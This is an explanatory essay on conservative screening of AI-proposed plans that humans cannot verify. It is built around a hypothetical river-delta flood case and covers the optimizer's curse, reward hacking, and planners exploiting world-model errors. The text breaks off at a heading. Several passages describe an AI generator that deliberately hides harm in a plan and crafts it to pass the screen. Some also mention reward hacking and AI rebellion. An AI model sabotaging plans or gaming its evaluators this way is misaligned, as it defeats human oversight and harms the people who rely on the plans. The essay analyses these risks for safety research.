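# Conservative screening of AI plans that humans cannot verify

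## What conservative screening is and when it is needed

Conservative screening is a way of choosing among plans proposed by an AI system when the people responsible cannot check what the plans would do. They favour plans that resemble what competent people already do, and plans whose estimated value stays about the same whoever estimates it, rather than taking the plan with the highest estimated value. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their users intend. A known drawback is that some of the plans that fail the screen would have worked better than the ones that pass.

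Suppose a government asks an AI to cut flood losses in a river delta where several million people live. Floods there cost 2 billion dollars in an average year. The AI returns two plans. One raises the existing dikes, and the experts who review it expect it to halve the losses. The other releases an engineered microbe that secretes a kind of glue and binds the silt in the river, so that the land builds up faster than the sea rises. The same experts estimate that the organism would cut losses by 90 percent. (The case is hypothetical and its figures are only illustrative.)

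The evaluator is the person, model or panel that scores plans before anyone carries them out. A plan's score is the evaluator's estimate of its worth, and its true value is what it turns out to be worth in practice. The organism plan has a higher score than the dike plan, but nobody knows how close that score is to the plan's true value. The dike plan's score is probably close to its true value, because engineers have centuries of records on how dikes fail.

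### Who proposes, who judges and who acts

The delta case assumes that the system that writes the plans does not also pick one and carry it out. Eric Drexler argued for organizing AI work this way, in an arrangement he called an open agency. In it, generative models produce many different proposals on request, and a separate, varied set of critics compares them and helps people select one. Other agents then carry it out in small steps, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors follow the results and guide revisions. Drexler contrasted this with an older picture of AI risk, in which a single agent forms its plans internally, perhaps in secret, and then acts on them.

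The separation has several safety benefits. A generator that only answers requests has no means to pursue a plan of its own. Plans must be written down so that other agents can act on them, and Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The process also discards most of what the generators produce, so generating a bad proposal does no damage by itself.

That last point makes the choice very important. Drexler explicitly says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of his roles. The generator in the delta case may therefore be much better at estuary ecology than the people who judge its proposals. Those people could bring in equally capable AI critics, but they would have to trust the critics without being able to check their work either. Separating the roles removes the generator's power to act on a bad plan, but it does not give the evaluator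 the knowledge to recognize one. If the evaluator approves a harmful plan, the agents that do the work will carry it out as competently as a good one.

Small steps and monitoring give people a second chance to catch a bad plan. With the dikes, a crew can raise one stretch, watch it through a flood season and change the design. But the organism reproduces, so after the first release there may be no later step at which to stop. Preventing harm from a plan like that depends almost entirely on the evaluation beforehand.

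### What makes a plan unverifiable

A plan is unverifiable when the evaluator cannot determine its important consequences before anyone carries it out. This depends on the evaluator as well as the plan, so a better evaluator or better instruments can make a plan verifiable.

Delay is one cause. If the organism damages the delta's fisheries in its thirtieth year, no observation the evaluator can make today bears directly on that damage. Side effects are another cause, because the list of possible ones is open-ended. The evaluator can test for toxicity to fish and for spread into neighbouring rivers, but not for harms that nobody has thought of. A safe trial in realistic conditions would help with both problems, but it isn't possible here. A laboratory tank leaves out the tides, the storms and most of the other species, and a trial in the delta would require releasing the organism.

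Finally, the generator might justify the organism with a simulation or a chain of argument that no reviewer can follow from end to end. This alone does not make an output unverifiable, and events in mathematics in late 2026 show why.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families, as Zvi Mowshowitz relates in his newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

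A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Mowshowitz notes that all three came from a cluster without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

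Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors found by then. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician cited by Infobae, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half. Reading these manuscripts is slow and sometimes hopeless. In late November, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had still not been checked. A number theorist whose own work it had simplified doubted that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

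Another proof from the same autumn is even harder to read, but mathematicians trust it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean with no explanatory paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages if written out. The groups that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it in one day.

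Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. And several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Each checker uses a small piece of code, the kernel, to test every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in another, so agreement among the checkers is strong evidence. No one at any stage had to understand why the hypothesis is true.

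Even this kind of check covers only the formal statement. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the accompanying Lean code and found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Peter Woit of Columbia University makes a sharper complaint about OpenAI's announcement on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the company's Lean proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes. That is one critic's reading, but even if he is wrong, somebody still has to judge whether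 the formal statement is the one that matters.

Nobody can write that formal statement for the delta, because "cuts flood losses and does no serious harm" can't be translated into axioms. Nor can a kernel check fifty years of ecology. A mistake would also be more serious, because nobody can remove a microbe from an estuary the way OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts the next day.

The mathematical cases also show where conservative screening would be a bad idea. No human mathematician would have produced Alpöge's 17 million lines, so a rule that favours familiar work would have rejected a correct proof. The rule would have had almost no benefit, because a nearly complete check was available. Screening makes sense where no such check exists and errors are serious or permanent.

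### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers in AI alignment, described the underlying idea first for concepts and then for plans. He calls a concept conservative if it is a fairly simple rule that covers the known examples and lets in as little else as possible. Suppose a learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which have little else in common with the examples. "Primes from 3 to 19" also fits and is more conservative, because it admits only three new numbers, 7, 11 and 17. A bare list of the four examples admits nothing new, so the learner couldn't use it to find a fifth.

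His practical example is a burrito. A powerful AI has seen five burritos and five other objects, and its task is to make a burrito that a person can safely eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the rule may also fit a burrito full of botulinum toxin, since none of the counterexamples contained any. The designers could add a burrito with botulinum toxin to the counterexamples, but the AI might then use ricin, or radioactive iodine if they added ricin too, and so on for other poisons. A conservative concept instead stays close to the positive examples. Since the five real burritos are not poisonous, this has a fair chance of excluding poisons that nobody listed. The rule has to apply to the physical burrito and not to pictures of it, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

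A conservative plan applies this to the method as well as the product. To make a burrito, the AI buys ingredients at a shop and cooks them, as people usually do, rather than building it with molecular machinery. In the delta, the equivalent is raising the dikes. Yudkowsky allowed that if every good plan contains an unusual step, the AI could flag it for a human to check.

He treated conservatism as one component among several that would make a powerful AI safer but not safe, and he did not offer it as a solution to alignment. He also pointed out that a conservative rule used to restrain a very capable search must have no loopholes, because even a narrow category may contain a few dangerous members that a hard enough search will find.

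### Familiarity, stability and two sources of harm

The plans Yudkowsky describes are conservative because they are familiar. A plan is familiar if a trusted source, such as competent people working in good faith, would propose it with appreciable probability. The reference distribution measures familiarity by giving the probability that this source would propose each possible plan. A quantilizer, for instance, is a rule that picks a plan at random from the top-scoring part of this distribution.

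Conservative screening adds a preference for low-variance plans, whose estimated value changes little across evaluators, models or possible futures. The results of such a plan can still vary widely from year to year. For example, dikes prevent nearly all damage in most years and fail badly in a few, yet hydrologists may agree closely on their average value.

Familiarity and low variance are different properties, although in the delta case the dikes have both and the organism has neither. Diverting the river so that it drops its silt on sinking land might be a familiar plan with high variance, if engineers often propose it but their estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of ten. A new lining for the dikes might have low variance because every model of its strength gives nearly the same answer, even though no engineer has ever proposed it. Familiarity is based on what happened when people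 did similar things, whereas low variance is based on agreement among current estimates. That agreement means little if all the evaluators learned from the same data and share the same gaps.

The harms that a screen has to catch also differ in origin. An exploiting plan scores well because the evaluator is wrong about it, whether or not anyone intended this. The organism would be an exploiting plan if the evaluator's model left out the effect of sticky silt on spawning fish. The generator might not have known about the fish; it produced many candidates, and this one scored highest partly because of that omission. A deliberately harmful plan contains harm that its author put there and hid from the evaluator. The organism would be one if the generator had worked out that it would ruin the fisheries, wanted that result, and written the proposal so that no reviewer would look there.

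The evaluator might see the same document and assign the same score whether an exploit is accidental or deliberate. An accidental exploit is not designed to pass the screening rule, so a preference for familiar or stable plans has a reasonable chance of removing it. But an author who means harm and knows the rule can write a plan that satisfies it, for example by proposing ordinary dikes with a weak point in the specification. A screen's success against accidental exploits is therefore not evidence that it stops sabotage.

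### The argument for screening

The case for conservative screening consists of several claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject others.

1. For some important tasks, AI systems can propose plans that no available evaluator can verify.
2. Choosing the highest-scoring of many such plans tends to select plans whose scores exceed their true values, sometimes disastrously.
3. Familiar plans are seldom disastrous, because trusted people have done similar things and have seen the results.
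4. Low-variance plans are less likely to owe their scores to the mistake of one evaluator or one model.
5. Therefore, restricting the choice to familiar and low-variance plans makes a disaster less likely.
6. The restricted set still contains a plan that is good enough for the task.
7. The forgone upside, meaning the value lost when the screen rejects a plan that would have turned out better than the one chosen, is an acceptable price for the lower chance of disaster.
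8. Therefore, people who must choose among unverifiable plans should screen them conservatively.

The third and fourth claims are much easier to defend against exploiting plans than against deliberately harmful ones. The seventh is a judgement about value, and the delta figures show what it involves. The dikes would save 1 billion dollars a year and the organism, if its score is right, 1.8 billion. Over fifty years, leaving aside construction costs and discounting, the forgone upside is 40 billion dollars. Suppose that a failure of the organism would leave the delta 400 billion dollars worse off than the dikes would have. If *p* is the probability of failure, the two plans are equally good in expectation when

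$$(1-p)\times 40 = p\times 400,$$

which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9 percent. At a failure probability of 2 percent the organism is ahead by about 31 billion dollars, and at 20 percent it is behind by 48 billion. An evaluator who could tell those two probabilities apart would have no need of a screen and could simply choose the better plan. The evaluator in the delta case cannot tell them apart, and has to decide whether a probable gain of 40 billion dollars is worth a risk of unknown size.

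The sixth claim is easy to accept here because dikes that halve the losses are clearly worth having. Some critics of cautious AI argue that only powerful and unfamiliar plans would help with certain problems, and the claim is harder to accept for those.

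## Why searching for the best-scoring plan finds the evaluator's mistakes

The case for screening rests partly on the claim that the highest-scoring of many plans tends to have a score above its true value. Much of this claim follows from elementary statistics, even if the evaluator is unbiased. The amount of damage depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. Researchers have measured that damage in planning software, and a study of research ideas suggests something similar for human experts.

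### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an evaluator scores *n* plans. Plan *i* has a true value $V_i$ and a score

$$S_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero on average. The evaluator is therefore right on average about any plan that someone names in advance. Let *w* be the plan with the highest score and *b* the plan with the highest true value. Because *w* has the highest score, $S_w \ge S_b$. Averaging over the errors gives

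$$\mathbb{E}[S_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_b] \;=\; V_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V_w].$$

So the winning plan's score is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes lift another plan above *b*. Selection causes this bias. A plan with a positive error is more likely to win than an equally good plan with a negative one, so the winner tends to be overrated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by their estimated value. The term seems to come from their paper, according to the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In their simplest illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of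 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that alternative should expect its true value to be 0.85 lower than its estimate.

The disappointment grows with the number of candidates. With the same errors and the same worthless alternatives, the average top score is 1.54 among 10 candidates, 2.51 among 100, 3.24 among 1,000 and 4.86 among a million. An AI that can write a thousand plans overnight therefore gives the evaluator many more chances to be wrong than a team of engineers who write three. The disappointment is smaller when the alternatives differ in value, because errors then have less influence on which one scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their paper's simulated figures for this case but kept that conclusion.

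### When the best-scoring plan is the wrong choice

An overrated plan may still be the best one available. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors follow one with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected true value of a plan with score *S* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(S-m).$$

This is the simplest form of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. It pulls each score towards the average plan's score, more strongly when the errors are larger. If $\sigma$ is the same for every plan, the correction lowers the winner's score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the evaluator should still choose that plan.

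The ranking can change when the evaluator's typical error is much larger for some plans than for others. Suppose that plans to protect deltas cut flood losses by 40 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The dikes score 50 percent with a typical error of about 5 points, and the glue-secreting organism scores 90 percent with a typical error of about 40. The corrected estimates are 49 percent for the dikes and 46 percent for the organism, so the dikes rank higher. But if the organism's typical error is 20 points, its corrected estimate is 58 percent and it ranks higher. The engineers can estimate the typical error for dikes from their records, but nobody has records of engineered organisms in deltas, so the error estimate required for the correction is missing for the plan that humans cannot verify.

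The shape of the error distribution also matters, especially its upper tail, which determines how often very large overestimates occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential function would make them. In the notation of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

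The normal distribution has thin tails. If true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correction halves every score. The best of 1,000 plans then scores 4.58 on average, but half of that is error and its true value averages 2.29. That is still far better than a typical plan, and a longer search would find a better one.

Now suppose that true values are still normal but the errors are heavy-tailed, with a density that falls as $1/\varepsilon^3$ for large errors. A plan could score 20 by having a true value of 10 and an error of 10, but a true value of 10 is about $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely than one near 0, while an error of 20 is only 8 times less likely than an error of 10. Almost the whole score is therefore error, and the plan's expected true value is about 0.15, barely above that of a plan chosen at random. At higher scores, the expected true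 value falls further towards 0. Kwa and his co-authors note more generally that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two moderately large ones. They also note that in some cases true value still grows without limit as optimization increases, because the score's error is not severe enough to prevent it.

Both kinds of error seem possible in the delta. An engineer who misjudges how a dike will settle is usually wrong by a limited amount, and errors twice that size are much rarer. But if the evaluator's model of the organism leaves out its effect on fish, the error is as large as the value of the fisheries, and nothing in the model limits it. A few dozen past plans with known outcomes would probably not reveal which kind of tail the evaluator's errors have, because the two kinds differ mainly in errors too rare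 to appear in so small a sample.

### A score that is usually right

In the heavy-tailed example, hard search ends with a plan of average quality. The plan can be worse than average if the features that raise a score also tend to come with low value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), by the University of Toronto economist Gans, gives a small example of this. The example is about a language model's outputs, but it works just as well for plans.

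A generator can produce three plans. Each plan's score is weighted 60 percent on its true value and 40 percent on a spurious feature, such as how polished the proposal looks.

| Plan | Probability | True value | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A plan drawn at random is worth 0.743 on average. Someone who tested the evaluator on random plans would be impressed, since the correlation between score and true value is about 0.88. But a rule that takes the highest score picks the third plan, which is the worst of the three and worth only 0.4. The third plan leads the first by just 0.02, and a maximizer acts on a lead of 0.02 exactly as it would on a lead of 0.2. (A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of the distribution would pick the first plan four times out of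 five.)

The damage depends on how hard we search. Best-of-N generates N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Applying it to these three plans gives the following averages.

| N | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 50 | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With few candidates, the third plan seldom appears, and the search mostly replaces the second plan with the first. The third plan has an 8 percent chance of being among the candidates at N = 4 and an 87 percent chance at N = 100. From N = 19 onwards, the search does worse than picking a plan at random, but the expected score keeps rising, so an evaluator who saw only the scores would conclude that the larger search was better.

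### The hacking threshold

In AI research, reward hacking occurs when optimizing a score increasingly exploits the score's errors. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the point at which it begins to do net harm. In a selection method with a strength *θ*, such as N in best-of-N, raising *θ* increases both the expected score and the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs departs from the generator's original distribution. The hacking threshold is the strength beyond which expected true value falls while the expected score and the divergence continue to rise. In the three-plan example, the threshold is N = 4.

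Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem about the shape of the curve. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability density of the selected output's score *x* at strength *θ*. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Stronger selection always makes higher scores relatively more likely. That is, if the strength rises from *θ* to *θ′*, the ratio $p_{\theta'}(x)/p_{\theta}(x)$ is larger for every higher score *x*.
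2. The derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to *θ* is continuous in *x* and strictly increasing in it.
3. True value, as a function of *x*, is bounded and never negative.

Under these conditions, expected true value either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Best-of-N satisfies the first two conditions if the scores are rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the highest of the N scores has density $Nx^{N-1}$.

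The theorem allows true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, although the paper describes a rise followed by a fall as inevitable. The theorem is also too strong as stated, because true value can change direction more than once even when all three conditions hold. Suppose that plans in the bottom half by score are worth 0, plans between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, plans from there to the 99.99th percentile are worth 0, and the few above that are worth 1. A random plan is then worth 0.40 on average, the highest-scoring of 3 is worth 0.60, the highest-scoring of 50 about 0.01, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost 1. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that applies to a fixed function, but the function in the proof varies with *θ*. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once as score increases.

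A theorem repaired this way still covers a plausible case, in which higher scores mean better plans except at the very top, where errors dominate. Khalaf and colleagues constructed this case from 60,000 language-model responses to a single prompt by making score and true value disagree only among the top-scoring responses. Even when the disagreement was limited to the top 5 percent, a softer selection rule beat best-of-N by about 10 percent from around N = 50. They also trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of an established one, which served as the true value, and added noise to some of the training labels. Several of these models produced the same rise and fall in true value.

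The method for locating the threshold needs a sample of outputs with known true values. A slower and better judge can supply that sample for a chatbot's answers, but nobody can supply it for the organism plan. An evaluator might know that a threshold exists and still be unable to tell whether the search has already passed it.

A short search also gives no protection against a deliberately harmful plan. In Gans's example, the third plan is dangerous because a long search eventually finds it. But an author who knew about the spurious feature and wanted to do harm could submit that plan as the only candidate.

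### Plans that fool a world model

Tian, Wen and Li observed the effect in working planning systems in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026). In these systems, a neural network called a world model predicts what a camera would see after a robot or simulated agent takes a series of actions. A planner searches for the series whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The world model acts as the evaluator, and its score is the predicted distance to the goal, so lower is better.

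Tian and colleagues mainly studied three simulated tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube. Wall had 148 problems, and the other two tasks had 200 each. They used world models that other researchers had released and a standard planner, the cross-entropy method. In each of 30 iterations, the planner samples 300 candidate plans of 25 actions each, keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores, and draws the next candidates from a distribution fitted to those. After every iteration, they ran the current plan in a simulator, so they had both its predicted score and its true result.

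On Wall, the planner solved 56 percent of problems after 11 iterations, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By iteration 30, its current plans failed on 52 percent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. In all 61 Wall problems that allowed a direct comparison, the world model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan than for the successful plan it had replaced.

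| Task | Best success rate during search | After 30 iterations | With actions kept in range | With round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Cube | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| TwoRoom | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The size of the effect varied a lot between systems. Of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8 percent. This variation helps to explain an earlier, more reassuring result. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that planners which follow the model's gradients exploit its errors badly, while the cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between predicted and true cost on a maze task called PointMaze.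 Tian and colleagues also found no losses for the cross-entropy method on PointMaze, but they did find losses on Wall.

The Wall failures came from incorrect position labels in the training data. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the labels record only one. The world model learned from both and underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. Its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner still chose plans with overly large actions because the model wrongly predicted that they would reach the goal. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected labels, success rose to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 percent.

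They also measured how much the search was selecting on error. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85 percent as large as the predicted difference. At iteration 20, it was only 44 percent as large, so most of a candidate's predicted advantage came from the world model's errors. This is an example of the optimizer's curse where the true values are known.

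### Detecting and repairing the failing plans

Tian and colleagues tried to detect failing plans with several novelty scores, which measure how far a plan's predicted outcome lies from the training data, but none worked well. They judged each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, where chance is 0.5. Distance to the nearest training example got 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, and the best of the other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63, respectively. The search had selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like the goal, so even the failing plans had ordinary-looking predictions.

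In conservative screening, a forecast in which the delta looks normal is not evidence that a plan is familiar, because familiarity depends on the plan itself and not on its forecast.

Tian and colleagues also tried restricting plans to actions within the range seen in training. This reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. It did not change that share on Cube, because only 3 percent of the actions there had been out of range. The failing Cube plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly, so a plan can be an exploiting plan even if every action in it is familiar. The restriction also lowered the overall success rate on both Cube and TwoRoom.

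Their own fix, the round-trip check, worked better. They trained a small network to look at two consecutive predicted states and infer the total of the five actions between them. The planner then penalizes a plan when this inferred total differs from the plan's actions, as when the plan calls for huge actions but the predicted states show only modest movement. On Wall, the check raised the success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the share of lost problems to 10 percent. Stopping the search at its best iteration would have reached only 0.56, and a penalty for disagreement among five predictors reached 0.61. For planners that had few failures to begin with, the check brought no significant gain, and on several tasks the measured success rate was lower with it.

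### From simulated rooms to river deltas

These tasks are tiny compared with protecting a delta, but they show that a planner can produce plans that exploit the evaluator without any intent to do so, since it only samples, ranks and resamples. They also show that an evaluator with an ordinary flaw can pass the usual tests and still ruin a search. Tian and colleagues expect the same wherever a planner optimizes against a learned model, including a learned model of human preferences. That is a reasonable guess, but their experiments do not test it.

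These percentages do not transfer to plans that humans cannot verify. Six of the 13 combinations were nearly free of the problem, but Tian and colleagues could tell which ones only by running every plan in a simulator that gives the true answer. An evaluator of unverifiable plans has no such simulator, so it couldn't tell whether a given case is nearly free of the problem.

The repair is also hard to transfer. It works because the relation between actions and movement is simple enough for a small network to learn from reliable examples. A similar check on the organism would use the forecast of new land to calculate how much of the microbe would be needed to produce that land. This calculation requires knowledge of how the microbe behaves in an estuary, which the evaluator lacks.

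The simulated agents can also recover by stopping partway, looking around and planning again. With replanning, the cross-entropy method solves 88% of the Wall problems without the check and 89% with it. The standard replanning procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. People can correct course in the same way when raising dikes, but not when releasing the organism.

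### Human judges of research ideas

The evaluator in the delta case is a panel of people, and people make different mistakes from a neural network. The closest evidence about human judges comes from research ideas. Earlier work had found that experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) followed this up by recruiting 43 researchers and randomly assigning each an idea to carry out, written by either an expert or the model. They then compared each idea's review scores before and after it was carried out.

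The scores of the AI ideas fell by significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The survey paper *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers scored the AI ideas higher on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. That final difference is not statistically significant, so it does not show that the AI ideas were worse, but the reviewers' initial preference for them on this measure was still a poor guide to the results.

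The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the AI system in the original comparison generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Its finalists therefore came from a very large search for ideas that look good on paper. A language model did the ranking and people wrote the reviews, but a feature that impresses the model may well impress the reviewers too.

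But the experiment did not vary the size of the search, so we cannot separate the effect of selection from other weaknesses of the model. The model may write ideas whose problems appear only when someone carries them out, even if nobody selects among them. Reviewers also judged the executed ideas by a higher standard, because they could look at experimental results instead of speculating. This may be why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. Having people carry out both the top-ranked AI ideas and a random sample of the rest would help show how much the search contributed.

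## Preferring plans whose estimated value is stable

An unstable estimate is one sign that a plan's score may be badly wrong, so conservative screening prefers low-variance plans. To apply that preference properly, the evaluator has to separate disagreement about a plan's value from ordinary variation in its results.

### Spread in outcomes and spread in estimates

Suppose the raised dikes prevent all flood damage in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year the delta loses 10 billion dollars. The average loss is then 1 billion dollars a year, with a standard deviation of 3 billion. Losses vary widely from year to year, but hydrologists would still agree closely on the average.

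The glue-secreting organism might have the opposite problem. In one ecologist's model it saves 1.8 billion dollars every year, while in another's it ruins the fisheries and costs the delta 5 billion every year. Neither model predicts any variation between years, but an evaluator who trusts the wrong one will be off by 6.8 billion dollars a year.

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of spread. If *V* is a plan's result in a given year and *M* is whichever model is correct, then

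$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[V \mid M]\big).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid M)]$ is the spread in outcomes, and $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[V \mid M])$ is the spread in estimates. For the dikes, the spread in outcomes is 9 (in billions of dollars squared) and the spread in estimates is close to 0. For the organism, if the two models are equally likely to be right, the spread in outcomes is 0 and the spread in estimates is 11.6. The totals are similar, so a screen that penalized total variance would treat the plans almost alike, even though only the spread in estimates reflects how wrong the score may be.

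People can have good reasons to dislike variable outcomes, since one terrible flood might bankrupt the province. But they can insure against known odds or build up a reserve fund, and any dislike that remains should be counted in the plan's value. Steady outcomes also don't show that a plan is good, since permanently closing the river mouth might be certain to kill the fisheries.

Both kinds of spread differ from an AI's own risk aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would prefer a modest but likely payment to a risky attempt at rebellion. That proposal concerns the gambles an AI will take to gain resources, and a risk-averse AI could still write a plan whose value its evaluators cannot estimate.

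### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

With a single evaluator, the simplest way to favour stable estimates is to rank plans by a pessimistic score, which is the score minus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$S^{\text{pess}}_i = S_i - \lambda u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the evaluator's uncertainty about plan *i*, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

In the earlier three-plan example, the plans score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, but their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third plan makes up only 2 percent of what the generator produces. Suppose the evaluator has seen many plans like the first two and is sure of their scores, but has an uncertainty of 0.1 about the third. With λ = 1, the third plan's pessimistic score is 0.54, which still overrates it but is low enough for the first plan to win. Any λ above 0.2 leads to the same choice, because the penalty only has to exceed the third plan's lead of 0.02.

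The penalty also changes what happens when the generator produces more candidates. The table gives the average true value of the selected plan.

| Candidates | Highest score | Highest pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.900 |

A short argument shows why this works. Suppose the penalty is large enough to cover the evaluator's error on every plan, so that $|S_i - V_i| \le \lambda u_i$. Let *p* be the plan with the highest pessimistic score and *b* the plan with the highest true value. Then

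$$V_p \;\ge\; S_p - \lambda u_p \;\ge\; S_b - \lambda u_b \;\ge\; V_b - 2\lambda u_b.$$

The chosen plan is therefore worse than the best plan by at most $2\lambda u_b$. This limit depends on the uncertainty about the best plan, not on the uncertainty about the thousands of others, so it holds however many plans are searched. If the evaluator understands the best plan well, the chosen plan will be nearly as good, but if the best plan is itself strange, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

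The argument fails if even one plan's error exceeds its penalty, because a search may find that plan. Hard optimization of a pessimistic score will still favour plans whose uncertainty the evaluator has underestimated.

In the delta, the choice of λ determines which plan ranks first. In the earlier figures, the dikes score 50 percent with a typical error of 5 points, and the organism scores 90 percent with a typical error of 40. With λ = 1, the pessimistic scores are 45 for the dikes and 50 for the organism, so the organism ranks first. With λ = 2, they are 40 and 10, so the dikes do. The ranking changes at about λ = 1.14. A company that builds a chatbot can try several values of λ on questions with known answers and keep the best one. The people of the delta would have to choose λ by judgement, because they have no set of similar plans with known results.

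### Learning how uncertain a score is

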